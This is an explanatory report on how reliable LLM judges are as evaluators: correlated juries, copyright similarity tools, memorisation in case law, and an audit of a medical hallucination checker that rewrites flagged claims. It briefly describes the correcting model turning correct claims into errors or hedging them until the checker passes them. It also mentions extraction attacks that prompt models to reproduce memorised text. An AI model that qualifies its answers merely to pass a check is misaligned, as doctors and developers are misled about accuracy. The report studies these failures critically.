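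effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

The jury was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A jury of independent judges with the same error rates was predicted to be right 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge takes human labels, so a jury can still help a developer without labels avoid picking a bad judge.

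Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges had been independent, that error rate would have been about 0.02%. A system that blocks content only when every judge flags it could therefore still make many mistakes.

Using models from different companies helped very little. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the result.

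Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues formed juries by sampling one model repeatedly, with enough randomness to vary its verdicts. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.463 alone, 0.475 as a jury of three and 0.482 as a jury of five. Since this judge was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its score to about 0.43. The scores barely moved because the correlation between repeated votes was above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. It was about 0.7 for the MiniMax models.

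Letting judges discuss a case may improve accuracy more than having them vote, but the evidence is weak. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3 1.7B with a much stronger model for up to three rounds of debate, accuracy rose by around 0.3 between the first round and the final verdict. But their software counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened, so some of the gain may come from replies that became readable in later rounds. Biskupski and Kleber tried a simpler version, in which a model reviewed its own verdict, and accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

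CopyJudge, the copyright evaluator for pictures, uses a debate among three copies of GPT-4o. Neither Kohli nor Yang and colleagues tested copyright judgements, but three copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. If one copy fails to identify a distinctive element as protected expression, the other two may well make the same mistake.

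## Checking copyright evaluators against people and the law

A copyright evaluator could pass every test of consistency and still measure something that no court would care about. Finding out requires a set of right answers, and somebody has to supply them. For the three evaluators that look beyond copied wording, this is where the answers came from:

| Evaluator | Who supplied the right answers | What they decided |
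|---|---|---|
| PSALM | The project itself | How similar 50 specially made pairs of passages should be |
| CopyBench | Human annotators | Whether listed events and characters appear in 82 stories |
| CopyJudge, main test | Human raters | How similar two images look, from 0 to 5 |
| CopyJudge, second test | The researchers | Which of 120 images infringe |

None of these answers is a lawyer's opinion or a court's decision.

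### PSALM's fifty test pairs

Scharrenberg and Sun made five pairs of short passages for each of PSALM's ten evaluators, one for each level from "clearly different" to "near-identical". They kept about half of the relevant features for the middle level and changed little more than names and settings for the top level. Reviewers checked that each pair matched its intended level, and doubtful pairs were revised until everyone agreed. GPT-5-nano then judged every pair five times, which gave 250 verdicts.

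Each evaluator came within 0.2 of the intended score at least 92% of the time. This standard is more generous than it sounds, because some neighbouring levels on PSALM's scale are only 0.2 apart. A judge that answers "very similar" when it should answer "near-identical" is off by 0.2, so its verdict counts as a match. Only 211 of the 250 verdicts (84%) hit the intended level exactly. The published averages imply this breakdown:

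| Intended level | Exact verdicts, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Clearly different | 50 |
| Somewhat different | 45 |
| Moderately similar | 39 |
| Very similar | 37 |
| Near-identical | 40 |

The judge never rated a clearly different pair as similar. It did worst on the "very similar" pairs, where a publisher's lawyer would probably most want help, and most of its wrong ratings there were too low. Character similarity and pastiche were the weakest evaluators. Each misrated its "very similar" pair (or, for pastiche, its "good pastiche") on two of five runs, once by two levels.

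Scharrenberg and Sun tried to change only one feature at a time, so two passages could differ completely in narrative voice and still share a plot. The perfect results on the "clearly different" pairs are therefore some evidence that an evaluator ignores similarities in features it isn't meant to assess. But each evaluator judged only five pairs, five times each, which is weaker evidence than judging 25 different pairs.

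The pairs also came from the same definitions as the prompts. A good result therefore shows that GPT-5-nano applied the instructions as the project intended, but a lawyer might reject the instructions themselves. Scharrenberg and Sun call the results "evidence of measurement stability, not of legal validity", and describe validation by lawyers, literary scholars and judges as the most pressing next step.

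### Fine-tuning mostly produced recitation

PSALM's main experiment tested whether a model picks up an author's style along with the author's sentences. Scharrenberg and Sun had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English from works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, all out of copyright. They turned these into about 500 training examples, each pairing a request for a scene with the matching passage as the answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, separately in each language and compared its answers with the original passages.

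On the passages that the researchers later tried to remove, the English model's average similarity score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 for style and from 0.21 to 0.99 for content (characters, plot, scenes and world building). The paper's abstract describes this as appropriation "extending beyond verbatim memorisation to abstract narrative patterns".

But average word overlap also rose, from 0.05 to 1.00, because the model was reciting the passages. The Dutch model did much the same, and about 90% of its answers on this set contained the entire source passage word for word. Two copies of one passage have the same style, plot and characters, so the high scores confirm that PSALM recognises a copy, as any copyright judge should, but not that it detects copying in different words. Scharrenberg and Sun write in an appendix that fine-tuning turned the models into near-perfect retrievers of their training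 passages.

### Is anything left after unlearning?

The second half of the experiment, on unlearning, is a better test. Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular material from a model. Scharrenberg and Sun chose about 130 examples to remove from the models and about 350 to keep. They used Negative Preference Optimisation, which makes the unwanted answers less likely and is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on everything else.

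The models no longer reproduced any of the forgotten passages in full, and average word overlap fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. Style and content scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.31. Scharrenberg and Sun interpret the remaining similarity as a trace of the books, and warn that a model can pass every word-overlap test and still "tell the same story in the same way".

To see whether a trace remains, the unlearned models need comparing with the same models before any fine-tuning. These are average scores on the passages to be forgotten:

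| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After unlearning (range for both languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, word overlap | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| English, style | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
| English, content | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dutch, word overlap | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Dutch, style | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dutch, content | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

In English, style and content ended up 0.02 to 0.13 above their starting points. Scharrenberg and Sun set 0.1 as the smallest difference that matters in practice, so there isn't much left to explain. In Dutch the difference is 0.15 to 0.27, which is harder to dismiss.

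Scharrenberg and Sun also report that unlearning reduced word overlap more than it reduced content scores, by about 0.16 in English and 0.21 in Dutch. They take this as evidence that a model can lose an author's wording and keep the style, but different starting scores account for the entire English difference. Before fine-tuning, the English model already scored 0.21 on content and only 0.05 on word overlap. Returning it exactly to that state would have reduced word overlap by 0.95 and content by 0.78, a difference of 0.17. In Dutch, their argument still holds, because both measures started at 0.04 and a complete return to those scores would have produced a difference of only 0.02.

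The Dutch model may therefore have kept something, but not necessarily the forgotten books. For some authors, the researchers removed only some of their books, so the model could have learned an author's style from the books it was supposed to keep. Language models translated all the passages, so the forgotten and retained ones may share features of the translation. A small model trained mainly on English may also have simply become better at writing Dutch fiction.

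Some of the extra similarity could also come from the prompts, if the original and fine-tuned models received different ones. According to the paper's methods section, the original models received abstract themes, while the fine-tuned models received the training questions, which name characters, settings and events. But according to an appendix, both answered exactly the same prompts.

The paper's statistical test can't show whether unlearning returned the models to their starting point. Scharrenberg and Sun describe it as comparing the unlearned and original models, but the averages they report are those of the fine-tuned models, on passages the models were supposed to keep.

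The better evidence is that some answers about forgotten passages still scored "very similar" or "near-identical", especially on characters and world building. A copyright owner would care more about a few such answers than about an average. But the original models must have produced some fairly high scores too. On most measures, at least half of the original English model's answers scored zero, so an average of about 0.2 means the rest averaged around 0.4 or more. The right comparison is therefore how often each model, given the same prompt, produces an answer very similar to the source passage. Having people read the highest-scoring answers beside the source passages, without knowing which model wrote them, would probably settle the matter faster than more statistics.

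### What people said about CopyBench's matches

Chen and colleagues asked people a smaller question than whether a story infringes. They took 82 stories by three versions of Llama 2 70B, and annotators marked which of a novel's listed events and characters appeared in each. Compared with those labels, CopyBench's automatic checks did as follows:

| | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 96% |
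| Precision | 68% | 93% |
| Recall | 87% | 95% |

The name search does well, but the annotators judged that about a third of the events the language model reported were not in the story.

A story needs more than five matches to count as event copying, so a single false match rarely matters. But the figures imply that the judge wrongly reports roughly one in ten absent events, or about two for a story that has nothing in common with the novel. A story with four real matches could therefore be wrongly counted as event copying. Chen and colleagues sampled up to ten stories for each number of matches the judge had found, so stories with several matches are overrepresented. Precision is probably lower on ordinary output, where real matches are rarer.

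The annotators checked whether an event was present, but weren't asked whether a story took too much from a novel. The results therefore support using CopyBench as a rough count of shared events, but they don't support the threshold of five.

### What people said about CopyJudge's images

Liu and colleagues tested CopyJudge on 4,000 image pairs from D-Rep, their largest dataset. A pair is labeled as infringing if its human similarity rating is 4 or 5. CopyJudge agreed with 75.7% of these labels. Results for the weaker methods in the paper imply that about 27% of the pairs were labeled as infringing, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with about 73% of the labels.

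CopyJudge's F1 score of 51.0% is more informative than its accuracy. Together, the two figures imply that CopyJudge caught about 47% of the pairs labelled as infringing and that about 55% of its flags were right. PDF-Emb, a detector trained on 36,000 other pairs from the same collection, caught about half, and two thirds of its flags were right.

CopyJudge did much better on the second test. Liu and colleagues generated images of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks, and chose 60 that they considered infringing and 60 that they did not. The published scores imply that CopyJudge caught 51 of the 60 infringing images and raised no false alarms. PDF-Emb's accuracy was only 62% on the characters and 82% on the artworks, so CopyJudge adapted better to new material.

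However, the hand-picked images probably include few borderline cases, and the people who picked them also designed the judge. Liu and colleagues also appear to have tuned each method's threshold on the test images, whereas a developer would have to set it before seeing the answers.

A smaller experiment on 200 D-Rep pairs suggests where CopyJudge gets its accuracy:

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
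| GPT-4o alone | 73.7% | 42.4% |
| With the legal steps (abstraction, filtration, comparison) | 76.5% | 44.8% |
| With debate | 75.0% | 43.5% |
| With image pairs that people had rated | 76.5% | 48.4% |
| With all three | 78.5% | 51.7% |

Among the single additions, rated examples raised F1 the most, as expected, since the examples and the test labels come from the same collection of ratings. The steps borrowed from American law helped less, but they may still be useful, because the raters were judging overall similarity and had no reason to ignore unprotected elements. Filtration might help much more on a test labelled by copyright lawyers, or such a test might show that the judge filters out the wrong things.

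### The closest test against legal training

The closest test of LLM judges against people with legal training concerns human rights law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLMs (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) graded the analyses. The students had trained extensively in the court's case law and could compare each analysis with the court's own reasoning.

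Everyone graded how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had covered the four steps of the court's usual approach. The analyses came from three prompts:

| Prompt | Students' average (out of 5) | Models' average (out of 5) | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| The court's official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |

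The students and the models ranked the prompts in the same order. But Raina and colleagues found that the model judges, though consistent, matched the students' grades only weakly, and concluded that they were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. A developer could have used the models' averages to choose a prompt here, but a lawyer would have needed a person to judge whether a particular analysis was sound.

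The last column shows the risk of testing an LLM judge only against court decisions. The expert's prompt produced the most thorough reasoning, yet GPT-5.4 predicted no more decisions correctly than it would have by answering "violation" every time. An LLM judge could agree with most copyright infringement decisions for bad reasons, especially if nearly all the test cases went the same way.

The comparison covers only 22 cases, and grading an argument differs from comparing two stories. Students may also grade differently from practising judges. Still, the comparison is a direct example of the gap in PSALM's validation, because the LLM judges gave stable grades but disagreed with people who knew the law.

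### Memorisation and copying

Lawyers' labels would help with substantial similarity, but people also dispute what technical evidence of copying means in law. Haviv and colleagues argue that researchers and courts have confused memorisation with infringement. In the technical sense, a model has memorised a text if someone can get the model to reproduce it. Infringement depends on access, substantial similarity and exceptions such as fair use.

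Memorisation and copyright infringement can occur separately. Researchers have extracted memorised phone numbers and book titles from language models, but copyright protects neither. They have also extracted stock images of a shop mannequin from image models, and copyright may not protect those either. An image generator can also draw a recognisable Super Mario in a scene that appears in no training picture. The drawing may infringe copyright even though the model hasn't reproduced a memorised image.

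Haviv and colleagues also deny that extraction proves a model contains a copy. Anyone with ordinary software can open a PDF, but an extraction attack usually depends on what the attacker already knows. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages from the book. Scientists can roughly reconstruct a picture from the brain activity of someone looking at it, but this doesn't show that the brain contains a copy.

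Copyright liability can also depend on who makes the copy. In the *Cablevision* case, an American court held that subscribers to a remote recording service made the copies, because they chose which programmes to record. By analogy, someone who works hard to extract a novel from a chatbot may bear some responsibility for the copying.

Haviv and colleagues quote the opposite view from A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the sense used by copyright law. They hold that this is true even if nobody can find the text in the model's parameters, as long as someone can extract a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work. Grimmelmann also co-wrote CopyBench, which warns against drawing legal conclusions from its scores, so measuring overlap doesn't commit a researcher to either view.

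Even if Haviv and colleagues are right, similarity scores are still useful for screening, and Haviv and colleagues accept benchmarks for that purpose. Near-exact copying can infringe even a thinly protected work, so a page of matching text is worth reviewing whatever its source. The reviewer can dismiss a match that turns out to be a list of phone numbers. A low score is less helpful, because word overlap misses retellings and PSALM's ability to catch them is largely untested.

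For outputs, Haviv and colleagues suggest four questions:

- Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
- Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
- Does it persist across different prompts?
- Would similar output arise without access to the original?

Existing evaluators help somewhat with the first two questions, and repeated requests with varied prompts can answer the third. The fourth requires a comparison with a model that has never seen the work. The scores from before fine-tuning in PSALM's experiment approximate such a model, and in English, comparing against them removed most of the apparent trace.

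### What courts have said

Courts have taken different approaches. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), a case brought by a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich Regional Court came close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's view. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, the court held that memorising song lyrics in a model's parameters is an act of reproduction, even if the model represents the lyrics only as probabilities, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining didn't cover this memorisation. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible because OpenAI controlled the model's design and training data.

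This is almost the reverse of the *Cablevision* reasoning. The Munich court started from the company's control over what the model can reproduce, while Haviv and colleagues emphasise the user's decision to ask for it. They note that the German court relied heavily on computer science research, so how researchers interpret extraction experiments can affect legal rulings.

An English court treated similar evidence more cautiously in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Getty got an image generator to produce Getty's watermark by imitating the exact structure of its own captions. Haviv and colleagues cite the case as an example of a court recognising that extraction depends on information the attacker supplies.

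American courts have focused more on training and on outputs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the court held that copying books to train Claude was fair use. In February 2026, Haviv and colleagues wrote that no court had decisively ruled that a model's outputs infringe, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of infringing outputs.

In May 2026, Whitford reported in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* that American judges were still requiring copyright owners to plausibly allege substantial similarity when claiming that AI outputs are derivative works. Showing that a work was in the training data is therefore not enough for that claim. Whitford calls the trend welcome for defendants, partly because infringing outputs could undermine their argument that training is fair use.

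### What a score could add to a case

If the publisher of *The Harbour Ledger* sued over the story in which Marta, rather than Ines, alters the shipping register, it would want to show, under the Munich court's approach, that the model had memorised the novel. The story is poor evidence of that because it shares almost no wording with the novel. Asking the model for the novel's opening many times and measuring word overlap would be more useful.

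In an American case about the output, the story would matter more. The publisher would need to identify protected expression that the output shares with the novel, such as the particular way the heroine swaps her brother's ship for a wreck. PSALM's written reasons could help a lawyer find and organise such parallels. An expert might discuss them at the first stage of the Ninth Circuit's test but not at the second, where the jury decides. A score from a judge model would presumably be excluded from the second stage too.

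| Question in the case | What an evaluator could contribute | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have access to the novel? | Long exact matches that recur across requests | Whether the text came from the novel or from a quotation elsewhere |
| Is protected expression substantially similar? | Matching passages, events and characters | Which parts are protected, and how much similarity is too much |
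| Does an exception apply? | Signs of parody, criticism or quotation | The effect on the novel's market |
| Who is responsible for the copy? | A record of how much the prompt supplied | Whether the law blames the user or the company |

The number itself would add little. If PSALM gave the story 0.8 for plot, the publisher's lawyer couldn't say how often courts find infringement at that score, because nobody has measured it. The other side could also point out that PSALM's weights and the spacing of its scores are design choices.

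Scharrenberg and Sun suggest another use that doesn't depend on a legal threshold. A developer could cite falling scores as evidence of reasonable efforts to reduce copying, and a copyright owner could cite high scores to dispute that those efforts were adequate. This use requires a judge that applies the same standard every time, which is closer to what PSALM's validation tested. But a fall from 1.00 to 0.30 is hard to interpret without the score of a model that never trained on the book.

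## Audits of judges inside working systems

In an audit, people examine the verdicts a judge gave as part of a complete system, where a search component supplied its evidence and other software acted on its replies. Most of the tests described so far examined judges in isolation. Auditors can measure a judge's precision by reading the outputs it flagged, but to find what it missed, they also need to read a sample of the outputs it passed.

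The best evidence of this kind concerns hallucination. For copyright checks, there is little beyond the companies' own product documentation.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited a research system that answers questions about European heart-disease guidelines and then corrects its own answers. They compiled 160 questions, of which 100 describe individual patients from published case reports and 60 ask for facts. A practising internist approved them all. For each question, the system worked like this:

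1. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory, with instructions not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, split the answer into claims.
3. Search software found the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini read the passages and marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote any refuted claims, and the system checked the new answer. This could happen up to three times.

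Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each one three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checking, the checker refuted 606 claims across all the runs. The auditors read every one:

| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination: the guidelines contradict the claim | 284 | 47% |
| Checker's error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
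| The claim is right according to another source, and the guidelines don't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The checker's precision was between 45% and 51% for all four search methods, so a developer who trusted it would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as it correctly identified. The best method searched only the guideline section that the question came from, which a live product may not be able to identify.

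The 50 claims in the third row resemble the earlier Halifax example, which was true but unsupported. The checker was instructed to mark such claims as unverifiable, so its verdicts on them are wrong even under its own rule. The 37 in the last row are harder to classify, because a doctor would probably want to know that an answer followed the wrong edition. Counting these 37 as real problems would raise precision to 53%.

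The audit may also understate the checker's precision. The internist confirmed the claims that the auditors labelled as real hallucinations, but the paper describes no similar review of the 235 they labelled as checker errors. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims and passages, its verdict matched the checker's on 113 of those 235. Masimov and colleagues suggest re-examining them. If all 113 turned out to be real hallucinations, the checker's precision would be 66%.

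Requiring both models to refute a claim would help only a little. They agreed on 383 flags, and the audit found that 234 of these were real hallucinations. Precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but the system would miss 50 of the 284 real hallucinations. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may share some of their mistakes.

### What the checker missed

Many of the 606 flags concern the same suspected mistake in different runs. Grouping them leaves 160 distinct claims, 59 of which are real errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of these errors on average, depending on the search method, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

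The 59 errors include only those that the checker flagged at least once, so these figures don't measure recall. Pooling every run and search method would give a score of 100% by construction, however many errors the checker never flagged. Each run also appears to have started with a newly written answer, so some of the "misses" may be errors that GPT-5.4 didn't make in that run.

Repeating the check also produces more false alarms. Across all the runs, only 37% of the distinct flagged claims were real errors, compared with 47% when each flag is counted separately. The checker flagged real errors repeatedly more often than false alarms, so repeated flags are a useful sign of confidence. Claims flagged under all four search methods were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged under only one.

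To estimate what the checker had missed altogether, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. They came from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had also judged. The internist reviewed all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and found 3 wrong. Of 89 randomly chosen claims that both models accepted, 2 were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their share of the sample gives

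error rate among accepted claims = (289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

The paper calls this the miss rate. It seems hard to reconcile with a checker that misses most errors, but the two figures have different denominators. The system accepted 14,274 claims, and 3.2% of those is about 452:

| | Real error | No real error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Checker accepts | about 452 | about 13,822 | 14,274 |
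| Total | about 736 | about 14,144 | 14,880 |

On these figures, the checker caught 284 of about 736 errors, a recall of 39%. It is a coincidence that this falls within the earlier range of 36% to 41%. Only about 5% of the claims were wrong, so the miss rate would also be about 5% for a checker that accepted everything, compared with 3.2% for this one.

The estimate is rough because it depends on five errors and one doctor. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

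The sample also covers only claims that the checker marked as supported. The system left unverifiable claims in its answers too, and it automatically marked any claim about an individual patient as unverifiable. If an answer stated the right threshold for surgery but wrongly concluded that the patient met it, the system would not have checked the conclusion.

All five errors in the sample were small distortions. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Of the 59 errors that the checker found, 25 were also wrong numbers and only 6 were invented references to the guidelines. Masimov and colleagues think that software that compares numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

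### When the system acts on a verdict

The same study shows what happened when the system rewrote the claims its checker had refuted. The table covers distinct claims and leaves out the two smaller categories:

| What happened to the claim | Real errors (59) | Correct claims wrongly flagged (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker but easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| Became a new error | 4 | 15 |
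| Stayed as it was | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or search methods | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 38 real errors and turned 15 correct claims into errors. When the checker wrongly refutes a claim, the system prompts the writing model to revise a correct claim. The model may change a correct number, which could give a doctor a wrong threshold, or qualify the claim until it passes the check.

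In 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search method, the cycle ended when the checker found no refuted claims. This does not show that the claims were correct, because the result reflects only the checker's own verdicts.

The final answers still contained 76 refuted claims, of which 27 were actually correct and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). Another 26 were original hallucinations that the system had failed to fix, and the remaining 6 were version mismatches and other new errors.

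The 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, which gives the paper's headline figure of 1.7%. This is a share of answers, not claims, and counts only errors the checker was still flagging. It excludes errors the checker accepted, including any introduced by correction. If the estimated 452 accepted errors stayed in the text, with at most one per answer, they would affect nearly a quarter of the answers.

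For the same reason, the system probably helped less than the paper suggests. Masimov and colleagues report that it cut hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten, but they compare 284 claims before correction with 32 answers after it. If claims are counted both times, known errors fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. With the accepted errors included, the total fell from about 736 to about 500, a reduction of a third. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate, the true reduction could be between 19% and 62%. That may still be worth having at under two cents per run, but a doctor would still need to check the answers.

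The study suggests that people could first check claims that the checker accepted but GPT-5.4 disputed. These were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for claims that both accepted. The 27% figure comes from only 11 claims, so a developer should test the pattern before building a review process around it.

### Counting reports of errors as errors

The checker's mistakes in the cardiology system distorted a total, but a judge's mistakes can also make one version of a system look worse than another. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdraws a claim based on such a comparison. The claim, from a June 2026 preprint, was that when AI agents read each other's messages, one agent's false belief spreads to the others.

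In the experiment, three agents planned a trip. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an adviser covered weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination and airport. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent's output went to both teammates. A judge compared every output with six true facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them.

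That rule fails when agents discuss each other's mistakes. Suppose the planner writes, "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." The planner has caught the error, but the judge flags the sentence because it mentions Lisbon.

The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues couldn't re-score them. In October 2026, three models from different companies instead re-scored 1,832 outputs from a later version of the experiment. For each fact, they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave the right value, or didn't address the fact. These are the results for the travel task with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, as an average share of the six facts:

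| What counts as a hallucination | No messages | All outputs shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong value (original judge) | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Any wrong value (three new judges) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value that the agent asserts | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value that the agent only attributes to a source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |

The apparent spread of errors came from agents reporting a teammate's claim. The planner and adviser produced 50 of the scored outputs in the sharing condition. By majority vote, the new judges found that 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the right destination, and none asserted the wrong one. The small fall in asserted errors could be due to chance.

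This is a bias in the comparison and not just noise. Mistakes made equally often in both conditions would cancel out on average, but agents can report a teammate's error only if they see it, and sharing is exactly what differs between the conditions. With A for the rate of asserted errors and T for the rate of wrong values that agents merely attribute to others,

measured difference = difference in A + difference in T

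More trials would only give a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

This bias can raise the measured rate by at most 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208, because the planner and adviser write 5 of every 8 scored outputs and the wrong destination affects 2 of the 6 facts. It would reach that maximum if every one of those outputs reported both wrong values and asserted neither. These reports actually added 0.204. Two other conditions, in which agents exchanged summaries instead of full outputs, raised T by only 0.019 and 0.015.

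A judge that flagged any wrong value would therefore favour a team whose members ignored each other over one that found and reported the mistake, and could lead a developer to choose the worse design.

The evidence that sharing spreads no errors at all is weaker. The main comparison has only 10 trials with sharing. In a later experiment with 40 trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.051 if two Claude judges both had to find the error, but rose by 0.016 if either one was enough. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong destination. Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for human labeling to check the re-scoring, but no labels exist yet. Reports of errors clearly inflated the original measure, but it is unclear whether sharing also spreads a few real errors.

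The experiment's instructions also encouraged agents to point out conflicts, which might have made such reports unusually common, but the effect persisted in the later trials without those instructions.

### Scoring logged answers

Products use judges in both of the ways described at the start. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, covers scoring answers that users have already seen. The judge reads the recorded question, context and answer, and there is time for it to check each claim separately. Langfuse suggests judging 5% to 10% of traffic, which is usually enough to see a trend.

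Langfuse also recommends running simple software checks on every answer first. One check flags any number that doesn't appear in the source, the kind of error the cardiology checker missed. It will wrongly flag some calculated figures and reformatted dates, but that matters less when a flag only sends the answer to a judge. People then review the judge's flags in high-stakes cases.

Some companies publish error rates for their judges. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, describe one built by Datadog, another monitoring company. It first reasons freely about where the answer and its source disagree, and a second, smaller model puts the result into a fixed format. Customers can choose to flag only contradictions, or unsupported claims as well. On RAGTruth, the human-labelled collection used in FaithJudge, Biswas and Vernier compared two prompts for the same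 model:

| Judge on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Datadog's method | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt from Patronus AI | 91% | 68% |

Datadog's method has the higher F1 score and might suit a team that reviews flagged answers. The other prompt might suit a team that blocks flagged answers, because its flags are more often right.

Microsoft sells a similar service for testing an application before launch. A GPT-4o model labels the application's answers for several risks, including protected material, and gives reasons. Microsoft says the service "doesn't automate any actions" and that a person should review the results. The company compared the model's labels with human labels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but describes the results only in general terms. It reports no results for protected material.

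### Checking answers before release

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check designed to respond in under 500 milliseconds, so that a chatbot can call it for every answer. That limit is longer than the few milliseconds in the engineering FAQ cited earlier, but too short for the repeated searches and rewrites in the cardiology system. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode for live products, which returns only a yes or no, and a slower mode for development, which explains its verdicts.

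Products also differ in what a score means. Google's check treats each sentence as one claim and gives the whole answer a score that loosely approximates the share of supported claims. In Google's example, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", written about *Titanic*, counts as unsupported because half of it is wrong. But if one sentence in a ten-sentence answer is invented, the answer might still score around 0.9, so a developer who blocked only answers below 0.7 would let it through. Google can also return a score for each claim, which avoids this problem.

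The Amazon Web Services guide *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that scores each answer for grounding and for relevance to the question. The developer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99, and the system can replace any answer below either minimum with a fixed message. Raising a minimum blocks more hallucinations but can block more good answers too.

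The check has two versions. The older one, still the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The newer one allows for reasoning and conversation. The two can score the same answer differently, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds if they switch. *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, by the consultancy Caylent, reports that a legal chatbot's scores fell during long conversations even when its answers were well grounded, but gives no figures.

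A check can also come too late when a product displays an answer as the model writes it. AWS warns that its relevance check may mark such an answer as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. To block irrelevant answers reliably, the developer would have to hold back the text and make the user wait.

Microsoft's check can also rewrite an answer to match its source, though this feature is still in preview. In one example, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The check changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the rate had since risen to 5%, the correction would replace a right answer with a wrong one and leave out the date that might have warned the reader. According to The Decoder's news report *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft has said that the feature aligns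 text with its sources but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Checking for protected material

Microsoft's live copyright check is much closer to text matching than to an LLM judge. It compares a model's output with an index of known text, and developers can block or revise a match. Microsoft lists four categories:

| Category | Examples of what the check should flag |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words |
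| News | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar |
| Selected websites (only webmd.com) | More than 200 characters |
| Recipes | Matching stories or creative descriptions of 40 characters or more |

This check has no category for novels, so even a perfect version could miss the closing lines of *The Harbour Ledger*. A separate check for computer code covers only material that was on GitHub by April 6, 2023.

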